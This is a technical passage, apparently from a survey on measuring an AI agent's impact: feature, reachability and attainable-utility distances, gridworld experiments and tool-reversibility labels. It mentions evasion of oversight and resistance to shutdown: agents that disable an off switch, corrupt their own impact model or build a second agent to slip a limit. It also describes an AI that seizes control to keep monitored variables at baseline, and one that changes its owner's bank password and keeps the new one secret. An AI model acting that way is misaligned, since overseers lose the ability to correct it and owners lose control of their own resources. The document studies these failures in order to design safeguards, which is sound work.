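The atom distance also depends on the agent's model of physics, because the agent has to predict where the atoms will go. Suppose the agent starts with a model that describes the world as atoms and later adopts a better one that describes it as quantum fields. The formula then refers to objects that the new model doesn't contain. Depending on the implementation, the formula might return zero for every action, and the bound would then permit all of them.

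Naiff and Goel discuss this problem for impact measures in general. They compare it to what happens when a person loses their religious faith and comes to see private blasphemy as trivial instead of grave. They also point out that an agent has a reason to corrupt its own model, since a model that predicts low impact lets the agent do more.

Even with the physics fixed, the measured change depends on how the world state is described. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a spinning fan, which may count as a constant environment or a constantly changing one. If an agent delays the fan by a hundredth of a second, the blade positions differ from the baseline for as long as the fan runs, but a state that records only whether the fan is on stays the same. Most people would prefer the on/off description, and the next family of distances starts from it.

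### Billions of variables

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) proposes describing the world by a very large number of variables, coarse enough to ignore individual atoms. Its examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the average brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io, and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. This coarse-graining puts two worlds with the same value for every variable in the same cell, and the measure treats them as equivalent.

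The baseline is a world in which the AI never came on. To make that comparison well defined, the signal that starts the AI passes through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. Write X for the event that the signal gets through and $V_w$ for the list of values in world w. One version of their penalty is

$$R = \max_w \big|P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)\big|,$$

the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any cell.

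The variables don't need precise definitions. "The Shanghai closing numbers" can simply mean the signal on a particular wire, even in worlds where the exchange no longer exists, because the purpose is to catch large changes, not to describe finance correctly. But the designer has to leave out variables that are tied too closely to the AI being on. The AI's own electricity consumption would immediately reveal that it was on, while a whole country's consumption probably wouldn't, because normal variation would hide the AI's share.

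The formula itself can give a large change a tiny R when there are many variables. R can never exceed the probability of the most likely cell, and with many variables every cell is unlikely. With thirty independent yes-or-no variables, each equally likely to go either way, there are about a billion cells, each with a probability of about one in a billion. If the AI forces ten of the variables to "yes" and leaves the other twenty alone, the probability of each cell that is still possible rises to about one in a million. R is then about 0.000001, although the AI controls a third of the variables. Adding variables makes this problem worse.

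Armstrong and Levinstein present their formula as one option among several, so its flaw doesn't rule out coarse-graining. Total variation distance, which also covers sets of cells, comes to 0.999 in the same example. But it ignores the size of a change, so an AI that is certain to push the pressure in Dhaka from one cell into the next scores as high as one that removes the atmosphere.

Coarse-graining can also draw the cells in the wrong places. It can merge worlds that people would find very different, such as two worlds with the same income and population, only one of which has a free press. It can separate worlds that people would find the same, if a trivial change in pressure moves the world from one cell to another. For a Lipschitz guarantee, merging is the more dangerous mistake because the distance then leaves out differences that matter to people, while separating worlds needlessly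 only makes L larger.

Armstrong and Levinstein address the danger of merging by using more variables, since an AI with a harmful plan would have to keep all of them near their baseline values at once. They admit that an extremely powerful AI could do this by taking control of the world and setting each variable to the required value. They hope that changes in the variables would reveal the plan before the AI got that far. This is plausible for an AI that has to gather power visibly, but it isn't proven, and a harmful act such as disclosing a password might not change the air pressure in Dhaka or the rotation of Io.

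### Weighted feature distances

Designers who want the size of a change to count can measure it directly. Naiff and Goel rewrite the proposal with numerical features and take the expected value of the largest change in any of them. Under that rule, once an agent has changed one feature by some amount, it can change all the others by the same amount at no extra cost. A weighted sum avoids this:

$$d_w(s, s') = \sum_i w_i \,\big|\varphi_i(s) - \varphi_i(s')\big|,$$

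where $\varphi_i(s)$ is the value of feature i in state s and $w_i$ is its weight. This is a pseudometric as long as no weight is negative. It is a metric if every weight is positive and no two states have the same features.

The earlier count of changed features is the special case in which each feature is 0 or 1 and each weight is 1. The choice of units is easy to miss in that case, but it becomes clear when the box is described by its position instead of only by which side it is on. In the table below, the vase and the record still count as 0 or 1, effort is as before, and harms add up.

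| Unit for the box | Weights: box, vase, record | Move the box | Break the vase | Disclose the record | L | K | K × L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metres | 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 50 | 500 |
| Kilometres | 1, 1, 1 | 0.002 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 50 | 500 |
| Centimetres | 1, 1, 1 | 200 | 1 | 1 | 200 | 50 | 10,000 |
| Metres | 1, 5, 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 10 | 50 | 500 |
| Metres | 0, 2, 50 | 0 | 2 | 50 | 500 | 1 | 500 |

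Moving the box counts as a bigger change than breaking the vase if distance is measured in metres, but a much smaller one if it is measured in kilometres, with the same room and weights. Raising the vase's weight to 5 while keeping metres also reverses the ranking.

The last column shows that no choice of weights can bring K × L below 500, because disclosure does 50 units of harm for 0.1 units of effort. Bad weights can make it higher, as centimetres do. Weights matter more if the designer caps the outcome distance directly. With the weights in the first row, a cap of 1 forbids moving the box but allows the agent to break the vase or publish the record. With those in the last row, the same cap forbids both harmful actions and allows the agent to move the box.

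One way to remove units is to divide each change by how much the feature normally varies. This works for air pressure, but a feature that has never changed has a normal variation of zero, so any change to it gets infinite weight. That may be about right for whether a private medical record has become public, but the same rule gives infinite weight to the position of a box that nobody has ever needed to move.

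The weights in the last row are the owner's harms, which raises the question of whether a designer can choose sensible weights without already knowing what people value. Armstrong came to think that a designer can't, and argues in *General alignment plus human values, or alignment via human values?* (Armstrong, 2021) that human values define which impacts are "large" or "dangerous". A commenter agrees but calls this a very weak conclusion, since any superintelligent AI will contain some information about human values. Even if it does, a bound restricts the agent only through the weights in the bound, so someone still has to put that information into the weights and check it.

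Naiff and Goel give reasons to think that this is easier than specifying values in full. People who disagree about whether an invasion is good can agree that it is a big change. Where two people disagree even about size, the designer can use the larger of their two distances, which protects what either of them cares about. Errors are also safer in one direction, because overrating an impact costs usefulness and not safety. (Learning weights from people's judgments comes up later, with the tests for harm.)

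### What happens to features left out

Leaving a feature out, which gives it a weight of zero, is a different kind of mistake from giving it a slightly wrong weight. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies the effect of leaving features out of a proxy reward, a stand-in for what people really want. Its model has four parts.

- The world has a fixed number of attributes, and people's utility U rises with each of them.
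- The attributes compete for resources. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with each attribute, and no attribute can fall below its own floor.
- The designer gives the robot a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest.
- The robot changes the world continuously until the proxy is as high as it can go, or grows without limit.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor. The proof is that otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute a little and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes. That would increase the proxy's value, so the final state would not be the best one for the proxy.

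Ending at the floor need not be terrible, since the floor might be high enough to be acceptable. The second theorem gives the conditions under which it is terrible. Suppose that, for every utility level u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a compact set (one that is closed and bounded). Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Then for any incomplete proxy of this kind and any level u, however low, utility ends up at or below u if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that if the compactness condition fails, this result fails for some incomplete proxy. Under suitable assumptions about U and C, the condition holds, for example, if each attribute gives diminishing utility for the resources it takes.

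Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Suppose the four start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, a total of 16, and none can fall below zero. A system that maximizes revenue plus engagement may pass through 5, 5, 5 and 5, where utility peaks at 20, but it ends at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, where utility is 14.1, lower than at the start.

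The theorems don't prove that an incomplete feature bound ends in disaster. The robot in the model maximizes an incomplete proxy, whereas a bound restricts an agent that is maximizing something else. The theorems assume that a higher proxy value is always better, but a distance is best at zero and gives the agent nothing to pursue. They also assume endless optimization, which would have to come from the agent's task, and a modest task may never use up anything important.

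The rest does carry over if the bound omits something people care about, and that attribute competes for resources with the agent's task and can fall a long way from its starting level. Suppose the recommender's designers tell it to maximize revenue and forbid any change in engagement or diversity. From the same start, revenue rises to about 7.1 and well-being drops to 0. Total utility falls from 16 to 15.1, but the feature distance stays at zero because it counts only engagement and diversity. With those two protected, the recommender could take resources only from well-being. An incomplete bound can therefore shift the damage to whatever it omits.

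Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a robot that somehow keeps every omitted attribute at its initial value. If the proxy equals true utility with those attributes frozen, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. They use this to support work on limiting impact, though they expect that protecting a large and unknown set of attributes will be hard in practice.

The result extends to a robot that keeps the omitted attributes only approximately fixed, and this is where a Lipschitz guarantee would help. Let δ be the distance the omitted attributes have moved, and let utility change by at most K per unit of that distance. Then

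$$\text{true gain} \ge \text{proxy gain} - K\delta,$$

and a guarantee on impact would supply $\delta \le L \cdot d_A(a, a_0)$. The difficulty is that δ has to cover the attributes that the designer didn't think of. A weighted sum over a list can't do that unless changes in the missing attributes also show up in something on the list.

Slightly wrong weights are a smaller problem for a bound than for a reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can either wait at a stepping stone or go on to a highly rewarded goal, after which it spends a very long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy gives even a small reward for being at the stepping stone, the agent that maximizes average proxy reward stays there. In a weighted feature distance, if harm is also a weighted sum, K is the largest ratio of a feature's harm to its weight. If every weight is within 10%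 of the right value, K is at most 11% too high. K becomes very large or infinite only if a weight is near or at zero.

### When a list of features is the best choice

A feature distance is a list of features with a number beside each, so people can read it and argue about it. When an agent exceeds its limit, an auditor can see which feature changed and by how much. Once the two states are known, computing the distance takes one subtraction per feature, whereas measures based on what the agent could still do require solving a planning problem for each state.

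They are also easy to use in training. *All's Well That Ends Well* (Griffin, Skalse and colleagues, 2022) studies penalties built from distances between states, which work with learning algorithms that have no model of the environment. The penalty at each step is γ times the agent's new distance from the baseline, minus its old distance. When these penalties are discounted and summed, the intermediate distances cancel, leaving only $\gamma^T d_T$, where $d_T$ is the distance at the final step T. An agent that moves a box out of the way and later puts it back therefore receives no penalty overall.

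Omission, the main weakness, is least serious in a closed system whose complete state the designer can write down, such as SafeLife, a test environment for side effects. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, place an agent on a 26-by-26 grid where patterns grow and die by the rules of Conway's Game of Life. To measure side effects, they run the world with and without the agent, average the contents of each cell over 1,000 later time steps, and compute the Wasserstein distance between the two results for each type of cell. An object that moves one square counts as about 0.2, and one that appears or disappears counts as 1. They call the measure "somewhat ad hoc" but easy enough to compute.

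Even there, someone had to choose what to measure. The safety score counts only green cells because the agent has no task-related reason to touch those patterns. When the world contains randomness, an agent that does nothing still scores above zero, because the two runs differ by chance. Its score is roughly 10% of the average number of randomly changing cells. Anyone checking a Lipschitz bound from samples would have to allow for that noise.

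Lindner and colleagues warn that, outside a closed system, designers may not keep control of the features. A more advanced AI might replace its features with finer ones to predict better, which would change the distance.

In a more practical case, such as a company database, the designer can count the rows an agent changes, give payroll rows a higher weight than log entries, compare copies from before and after, and restore the old copy if the total is too high. The same approach works for a machine whose valves, temperatures and stock of material are all on record, provided that nothing else in the building depends on it. A weighted feature distance is probably the best choice available in such cases, since anything more elaborate would be harder to check and would not protect more.

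A complete state also has to include who has seen the data. If an agent copies every customer's details and sends them to a stranger, no row changes, so the distance between the database before and after is zero. The designer has to either add a log of reads and outgoing messages to the state or block every way of sending data out.

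## Measuring world change by which states remain reachable

People worry less about an agent that edits a database if they can restore yesterday's copy. Reachability distances are based on this difference between reversible and permanent changes. Computing one requires the set of possible states and a way to work out which of them the agent can still reach, but no list of weighted features.

### From reachability to a distance

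Krakovna and colleagues start from the reachability of a state y from a state x:

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \, E\big[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor of at most 1. If the best route always takes three steps and $\gamma_r$ is 0.9, then R is 0.9³, or about 0.73. If there is no route, R is 0, and the reachability of a state from itself is 1. With $\gamma_r = 1$, the undiscounted version, the length of the route doesn't matter, and R is the highest probability with which the agent can ever reach y. Krakovna and colleagues prove that the discounted version approaches the undiscounted one as $\gamma_r$ approaches 1.

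The simplest distance to build from this is *unreachability*, which measures how hard it would be to get from the actual state s back to the baseline state s′:

$$d_{UR}(s;s') = 1 - R(s;s').$$

Relative reachability looks at every state x in the set S of all states, not just at the baseline. For each x, it takes the amount by which x has become harder to reach than it would have been from the baseline, and counts 0 if x has become easier to reach. It then averages:

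$$d_{RR}(s;s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \max\big(R(s';x) - R(s;x),\, 0\big).$$

Both formulas obey the triangle inequality. The proofs are not from Krakovna and colleagues, but they are short. For unreachability, an agent that wants to get from x to z can always go to y first and then on to z, so R(x;z) is at least R(x;y) · R(y;z). Write u for 1 − R(x;y) and v for 1 − R(y;z). Then

$$1 - R(x;z) \le 1 - (1-u)(1-v) = u + v - uv \le u + v.$$

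For relative reachability, take a third state t. The drop in the reachability of x between s′ and s is the drop between s′ and t plus the drop between t and s. If we replace negative drops with 0, the whole drop is at most the sum of the two parts. The triangle inequality therefore holds for each x, and so for the average.

Neither distance is symmetric, because an agent may easily break a vase but be unable to mend it. With a discount, both are quasi-metrics, since only the baseline has a reachability of exactly 1 to the baseline. Without a discount, both are zero whenever the agent can return to the baseline with certainty, so unreachability is a quasi-metric only if no state can reach a different one with certainty. Otherwise, both undiscounted distances are quasi-pseudometrics.

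Relative reachability is never larger than unreachability, because an agent that can return to the baseline can then reach every state reachable from there. A Lipschitz bound on unreachability therefore also holds for relative reachability, with the same L.

### A limit on losses only

A distance that depends on direction works in a Lipschitz guarantee as long as the designer puts the actual state first and the baseline second. In the room, the undiscounted relative reachability from the baseline "intact" to the actual state "broken" is 0.5. If a programmer swaps the two arguments, it is 0, because an agent with an intact vase can still break it, and the guarantee would then permit the damage.

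Even in the right order, the bound limits only losses of reachability. An agent that finds the master key to a building can reach more states than before and loses none, so its distance from the baseline is 0. Krakovna and colleagues saw a version of this in a small grid world where the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise stop it before it reached its goal. With inaction as the baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalized for both losses and gains left it alone.

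Counting absolute differences |R(s′;x) − R(s;x)| makes the distance symmetric and keeps the triangle inequality, so the result is a metric or pseudometric. But it also counts improvements as impact. An agent that repairs a lift makes floors reachable again, and the bound would restrict the repair as much as breaking the lift. Krakovna and colleagues concede that penalizing all differences can hinder desirable change.

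Naiff and Goel also note that an agent can avoid a limit on gains by building a second agent to hold the new abilities. The measure covers only what the first agent can do, so the gain doesn't register. The agent can't avoid a limit on losses this way.

### One vase or a hundred

At the start, the agent can reach all eight states of the room. Moving the box loses none of them, because the agent can move it back. Breaking the vase loses the four states in which the vase is intact. Disclosing the record also loses four. After both permanent changes, only two states are left, so six are lost. The table assumes that every action takes one time step.

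| What the agent has done | Unreachability, undiscounted | Relative reachability, undiscounted | Relative reachability, $\gamma_r$ = 0.99 | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved the box | 0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Broken the vase | 1 | 0.5 | 0.495 | 2 |
| Disclosed the record | 1 | 0.5 | 0.495 | 50 |
| Broken the vase and disclosed the record | 1 | 0.75 | 0.741 | 52 |

This is already better than counting atoms or changed features, because moving the box gets a distance at or near zero without anyone setting a weight. Disclosure is also as far from the baseline as a broken vase, though it takes a tenth of the effort. With the undiscounted distance, L is 0.5/0.1 = 5 and K, measured from the starting state, is 50/0.5 = 100. Their product is 500, the same as for the better feature distances.

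The last row is less encouraging. Two permanent changes count as 0.75 and not as 1, and the shortfall gets worse with more of them. Suppose a room contains n vases and nothing else, so that it has 2ⁿ states. After the agent breaks k vases, it can reach $2^{n-k}$ of them, and relative reachability is

$$1 - 2^{-k}.$$

Breaking the first vase adds 0.5, the second 0.25, the tenth about 0.001 and the hundredth less than 10⁻³⁰. Krakovna and colleagues also get 0.5 for breaking one vase in a room with two, but they don't extend that example to more vases.

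Relative reachability was introduced because unreachability "equally penalizes the agent for breaking one vase or a hundred vases". Under relative reachability, the penalty is 0.5 for one vase and almost 1 for a hundred, a difference of only a factor of two. The original problem can also return, because an agent that has already made many irreversible changes has almost no reason to avoid another. If an agent has to break ten eggs for an omelette, and each egg is a separate feature of the state, then knocking over a vase afterwards adds only about 0.0005 to the penalty.

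The K needed for a Lipschitz guarantee depends on which states the designer compares. If breaking a vase does 2 units of harm, a K of about 200 covers a hundred broken vases when the designer compares the final state with the starting state. If the bound has to hold at each step, K must exceed 10³⁰, because breaking the hundredth vase does 2 units of harm but moves the world a distance of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

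In the vase room, a designer could fix this by defining the distance as the drop in the base-2 logarithm of the number of reachable states, so that every broken vase adds exactly 1. In a deterministic world, that logarithm is the agent's *empowerment*, a measure of how much control the agent has over its future state. Krakovna and colleagues considered penalizing losses of empowerment but rejected the idea because the agent could lose some states and gain others while the total stayed the same. For example, it might swap a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt for a vase, which then breaks. Such an offset can't happen in the vase room, where every state the agent gets to was already reachable at the start, but it can in a world that changes by itself.

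### Three gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested both distances as penalties in three small gridworlds. Sushi and Vase are the conveyor-belt cases described with the baselines. In Sushi the agent should leave the customer's dish alone, and in Vase it shouldn't put the vase back. In Box, the agent has to push a box out of its way, and if it takes the short route, it pushes the box into a corner where nobody can get it out.

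The agents learned over 10,000 episodes. The published scores are averages over 20 random seeds, scaled so that 1 is the best behaviour and 0 is the bad behaviour the environment tests for. The next table shows which of the three baselines (starting state, inaction and stepwise inaction) led to the bad behaviour when combined with each distance.

| Distance | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
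| Unreachability, discounted | none | inaction | all three |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | none | none | all three |
| Relative reachability, discounted | starting state | inaction | none |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses only | starting state | none | none |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, all differences | starting state | inaction | none |

Unreachability fails in Box because it gives both routes the maximum distance of 1, so the agent takes the shorter one. The exact starting state is out of reach on either route. If the agent takes the longer route and pushes the box to the right, it can push the box back, but it then stands on the wrong side of the box. Relative reachability assigns a larger distance to pushing the box into the corner, because doing so makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable.

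Unreachability did well in Sushi because it had no effect on the agent's behaviour. The belt moves whatever the agent does, so with the starting state as baseline, the distance is always 1. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in Sushi and 0.98 in Vase, so the experiments in those two worlds mostly test whether a penalty makes things worse. Only Box tests whether a penalty prevents damage that the agent would otherwise do.

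Relative reachability passed all three tests with stepwise inaction as the baseline, and its undiscounted, losses-only version passed them with plain inaction. This is good evidence that the measure can distinguish recoverable positions from irrecoverable ones. However, none of these worlds requires a long series of permanent changes, where we should expect problems based on the vase calculation.

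### Which states count, and for how much

The average gives every state the same weight, so disclosure and a broken vase both score 0.5 in the room, although one is 25 times as harmful as the other. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state its own weight, perhaps learned from human feedback.

In the room, suitable weights can make the scores exactly proportional to harm. The designer can put a total weight of 2/52 on the states where the vase is intact and the record disclosed, 50/52 on those where the vase is broken and the record private, and 0 on the rest. Breaking the vase then scores 2/52, disclosing the record scores 50/52, and doing both scores 1. But nobody would arrive at these weights by asking which states matter, since they give the starting state a weight of 0. The designer would have to work them out from the harms, which they were hoping not to have to write down.

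Weighting states equally isn't neutral either, because the result depends on how finely the designer divides the world into states. Suppose the description of the room records which of nine patterns the pieces of the vase form, and the agent can choose the pattern. The vase then has ten possible conditions, and breaking it leaves the agent with one. Relative reachability rises from 0.5 to 0.9 only because the shards are described in more detail, while disclosure stays at 0.5.

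If the state description includes every speck of dust, the agent can never return exactly to an earlier state, so moving a box counts as just as irreversible as burning it. Krakovna and colleagues offer a version for large state spaces in which the agent gets partial credit of $e^{-\delta}$ for reaching a state at distance δ from the target. This solves the dust problem, but δ is itself a distance between world states, so the designer still has to choose one. A weighted feature distance might be good enough, since small errors in δ would only blur which states count as the same.

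### Harm that the agent could undo

Without a discount, any change that the agent can reverse with certainty has distance 0, however much harm it does in the meantime. If an agent pushes the box in front of a fire exit and leaves it there for a month, the distance is still 0 because the agent could move the box back, even if it never does.

A discount gives reversible changes a positive distance. In the room, moving the box scores $1-\gamma_r$ times as much as breaking the vase, or one hundredth as much when $\gamma_r$ is 0.99. But this measures how many steps it takes to undo a change, so blocking a fire exit scores the same as moving a box across an empty floor. Krakovna and colleagues point out that discounted reachability also counts a state as close when the agent can reach it in one very costly step, and they propose adding a term for such costs.

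Discounting also has a drawback. In the Vase experiment, the undiscounted, losses-only version passed with inaction as the baseline because lifting the vase off the belt was reversible and therefore incurred no penalty. The discounted version penalized the agent for as long as the vase was off the belt, so the agent put it back, and it broke.

### Future tasks

Two years later, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, gave a reason why reachability should matter. They argued that side effects are bad because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. For example, an agent that has broken the vase can't put flowers in it.

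They model this by supposing that the agent gets a random second task after the current one. Each possible second task is to reach some goal state, and the agent earns an extra reward based on how quickly it could do so. If the only possible second task is to restore the starting state, this is the familiar reward for reversibility. If every state is a possible goal, the extra reward also covers everything else the agent might have to do.

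On its own, this would give the agent a reason to take the customer's sushi again, so the method also needs a baseline. The agent gets credit for a goal only when both it and an imaginary copy that did nothing during the current task would have reached it. If the agent needs n steps and the copy needs n′, the reward in a deterministic world is

$$\gamma^{\max(n,n')} = \gamma^{n'} - \max(\gamma^{n'} - \gamma^{n},\, 0).$$

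The first term depends only on the baseline, so the agent can't affect it. The second term, averaged over all goals, is relative reachability. The two approaches therefore create the same incentives in this case, and Krakovna and colleagues prove that an agent that receives only the extra reward can do no better than follow the baseline. They leave open the case with chance events. If a visitor knocks over the vase one time in ten, the agent should leave the visitor alone that time and keep the vase safe the other nine. This requires comparing the outcome with a baseline in which the same chance events occur, and they don't know how to make that comparison outside a simulation.

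In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues also take a different view of baselines, recommending inaction from the start over stepwise inaction. In their example, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase indoors if the door stays open. With stepwise inaction, the agent takes the full penalty when it opens the door and gains nothing by closing it. With inaction from the start, it has a reason to close the door. They would rely on the task reward to stop the agent from undoing its own good work. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward that continues after the task is done gives the agent a reason to avoid being switched off.

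The experiments used Sushi, Box, a version of Vase with the vase on the shortest path, and two puzzles in which the agent collects coins and may trap boxes against walls. Each figure is the average number of bad outcomes per episode.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
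| Future tasks with baseline, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Collecting a coin is irreversible, so the reversibility reward disappears with the first coin and the agent no longer has an incentive to avoid the boxes. The future-tasks agent went around them. These results are stronger than those of 2018 because the weight on the extra reward was the largest that still let the agent do its task, and a designer can find that weight without knowing the true preferences. Two or three coins are probably too few for the halving in the vase example to matter.

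Relative reachability is still the better form for a Lipschitz guarantee. Naiff and Goel turn the future-tasks reward into an impact measure by subtracting it from 1, but the result is usually positive even when the actual state and the baseline are identical, so it isn't a distance. The future-tasks view does offer a more natural way to set weights, because it is easier to ask the owner of the room which jobs they might want done next year than to ask how much weight to put on "vase broken, record private".

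### Whose abilities?

Reachability depends on the agent's abilities and no one else's. *Be Considerate* (2021) makes this explicit in its comparison with the future-tasks approach, which bases extra reward on the agent's own ability to complete later tasks. Naiff and Goel call such measures *indexical*, a word philosophers use for terms like "I" and "here" whose meaning depends on who is speaking.

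Suppose an agent changes the password to its owner's bank account and keeps the new one secret. The owner is locked out, but the undiscounted distance is 0 because the agent can change the password back at any time. If the agent instead damages its own arm, it may lose a large share of the states it could reach, although nobody else is worse off.

The distance also shrinks as the agent gets more capable. Once the agent can mend vases perfectly, breaking one no longer counts as a permanent change. This is reasonable if the agent does mend them, but a guarantee that limits a weak agent to one broken vase would let a stronger agent break any number that it could repair.

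A designer could compute reachability for the owner instead of the agent, or compute it for both and take the larger distance. The password change would then count as a loss. The proofs of the triangle inequality still work, because they don't depend on whose policies R describes. But the designer needs a model of what the owner can do, which is much harder to get than a model of the agent's own actions.

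### Computing it

The exact distance requires computing how reachable each state is from every other. That is 64 pairs in the room, but a hundred vases have about 10³⁰ states and 10⁶⁰ pairs. Krakovna and colleagues say the exact measure is intractable beyond gridworlds.

In practice, their agents estimate reachability from experience. In the 2018 experiments, an agent starts by assuming that it can't get from any state to any other, and corrects this as it finds routes. This is a sensible way to train, but it breaks a proof of the guarantee in two ways. First, a state counts as already unreachable if the agent hasn't yet found a route to it from the baseline, so losing that state doesn't add to the measured distance. Second, the estimates change as the agent learns, but the triangle inequality lets a designer bound the total distance by adding up the distances of successive steps only if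 all of them use the same R.

Sampling can be sound if the designer draws states at random from all possible states, not just from those the agent has visited, and works out the reachability of each one exactly. With 1,000 sampled states, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of random samples, guarantees that the estimate for a given pair of actual and baseline states is within 0.05 of the true value with a probability of at least 98%, however many possible states there are. But an error of 0.05 is larger than the contribution of the fifth broken vase, so the designer could use the estimate to detect little beyond the first few permanent changes.

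### Reversibility labels for language-model agents

Language model agents act by calling tools, such as programs that send emails or change bookings. Nobody can list the states of the world these tools affect, so in recent work people label each tool by how far its effects can be undone.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) lists, for each tool, which other tool reverses it and how reliably. Before the agent acts, its program looks for a sequence of calls that would undo the action and scores that sequence from 0 to 1. An exact reversal scores near 1, a refund with a fee scores less, and an effect on the outside world scores 0. A sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and the program blocks any action whose score is below 0.8. Like unreachability, this score doesn't depend on the number of irreversible steps, since one is enough to bring it to 0.

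Kang and colleagues tested the program with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Average task reward rose in 8 of the 18 model-and-business combinations. On airline tasks, it rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for four models but fell for the two that did best without the program. In the shop, it fell for five of the six. Kang and colleagues note that reward doesn't directly measure how much harm the program prevented, so these results mainly show how much it interferes with the tasks.

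Hand-made labels can account for disclosure better than a naive state description. If the state description covers only the mailbox, deleting a sent message restores the earlier state. But Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, class sending an email as destructive because the recipients have read it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) similarly distinguishes an agent's own context, which a developer can always cut back to an earlier point, from the state of the world, which can only partly be rolled back.

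*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts tools into five classes, from no effect to irreversible. It counts a change as fully restorable only if someone has recorded the earlier state, the agent's user already has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen the change. Of the 536 tools labelled, 333 have no effect on the outside world and 115 are irreversible.

Their experiments also show that returning to the starting state can destroy other people's work. In eight tests, a colleague edited a file after an agent had edited it, and the agent's change was then undone from a saved copy. The colleague's work was lost every time. In a similar database test, removing a table that the agent had created also erased a row that someone had since added to it. The database then matched its original state exactly, so its distance from the starting state was 0. Measuring distance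 from inaction since the start has the same fault, because without the agent there would have been no table to add a row to. Measuring from stepwise inaction does detect the loss, since it compares removing the table with leaving it alone.

The labels are uncertain. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with the help of an AI system, 75 of his ratings matched the originals and 67 were higher. Waghmare and Sufi attribute part of the disagreement to different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. A designer who turns such classes into an outcome distance has to settle those questions for each tool, because reclassifying one tool from "restorable" to "irreversible" can raise L for the whole system.

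## Measuring world change by attainable utility

Relative reachability gives every state the same importance unless the designer weights the states by hand. *Attainable utility* starts from goals instead. The designer writes down several reward functions, works out the best long-run score the agent could still get on each, and measures how much those scores have changed. Breaking a vase lowers the best possible score on every goal that needs an intact vase and leaves most other scores alone. (If each reward pays for reaching one particular state, and only losses count, the result is essentially relative reachability.)

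### The penalty

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced the idea in *Conservative Agency* as a penalty called attainable utility preservation (AUP). They expect designers to get the task reward wrong at first and correct it later, but the correction comes too late if the agent has already wrecked the factory's equipment. They hope that an agent that stays able to do well on many arbitrary goals will also stay able to do well on the right goal, even if it isn't among them.

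Besides the task reward R, the designer supplies a finite set $\mathcal{R}$ of auxiliary reward functions. For each of these, the Q-value $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the expected discounted total of $R_i$ if the agent takes action a in state s and from then on acts as well as possible for $R_i$. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

$$\text{PENALTY}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{|\mathcal{R}|} \big|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|.$$

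The agent never pursues the auxiliary rewards. It only calculates how well it could do on them.

The size of a Q-value is arbitrary, because doubling a reward function doubles its Q-values without changing which behaviour is best. Turner and colleagues therefore divide the penalty by a scaling term. One choice, for positive rewards, is the sum of the Q-values of doing nothing:

$$\text{SCALE}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{|\mathcal{R}|} Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing).$$

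The other choice is to divide by the penalty of a mild reference action. At each step, the agent receives its task reward minus λ times the scaled penalty.

### From penalty to distance

The penalty compares two actions, but a Lipschitz guarantee needs a distance between outcomes. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, his doctoral thesis, defines one. Let $V^*_R(s)$ be the best expected discounted total of R that the agent can get from state s, and let $\mathcal{D}$ be a probability distribution over reward functions with values between 0 and 1. The attainable utility distance between two distributions over states, Δ and Δ′, is

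$$d_{AU}(\Delta, \Delta') = E_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big|E_{s\sim\Delta}\big[V^*_R(s)\big] - E_{s'\sim\Delta'}\big[V^*_R(s')\big]\Big|.$$

If the designer draws the auxiliary rewards from $\mathcal{D}$, the average difference in Q-values is an estimate of γ times this distance. The factor γ appears because an action's effects start one step later.

Turner proves that the distance is a metric if $\mathcal{D}$ is continuous, which roughly means that $\mathcal{D}$ spreads its probability smoothly over reward functions. The absolute value makes the distance symmetric and nonnegative. The triangle inequality holds for each reward function, so it also holds for the average.

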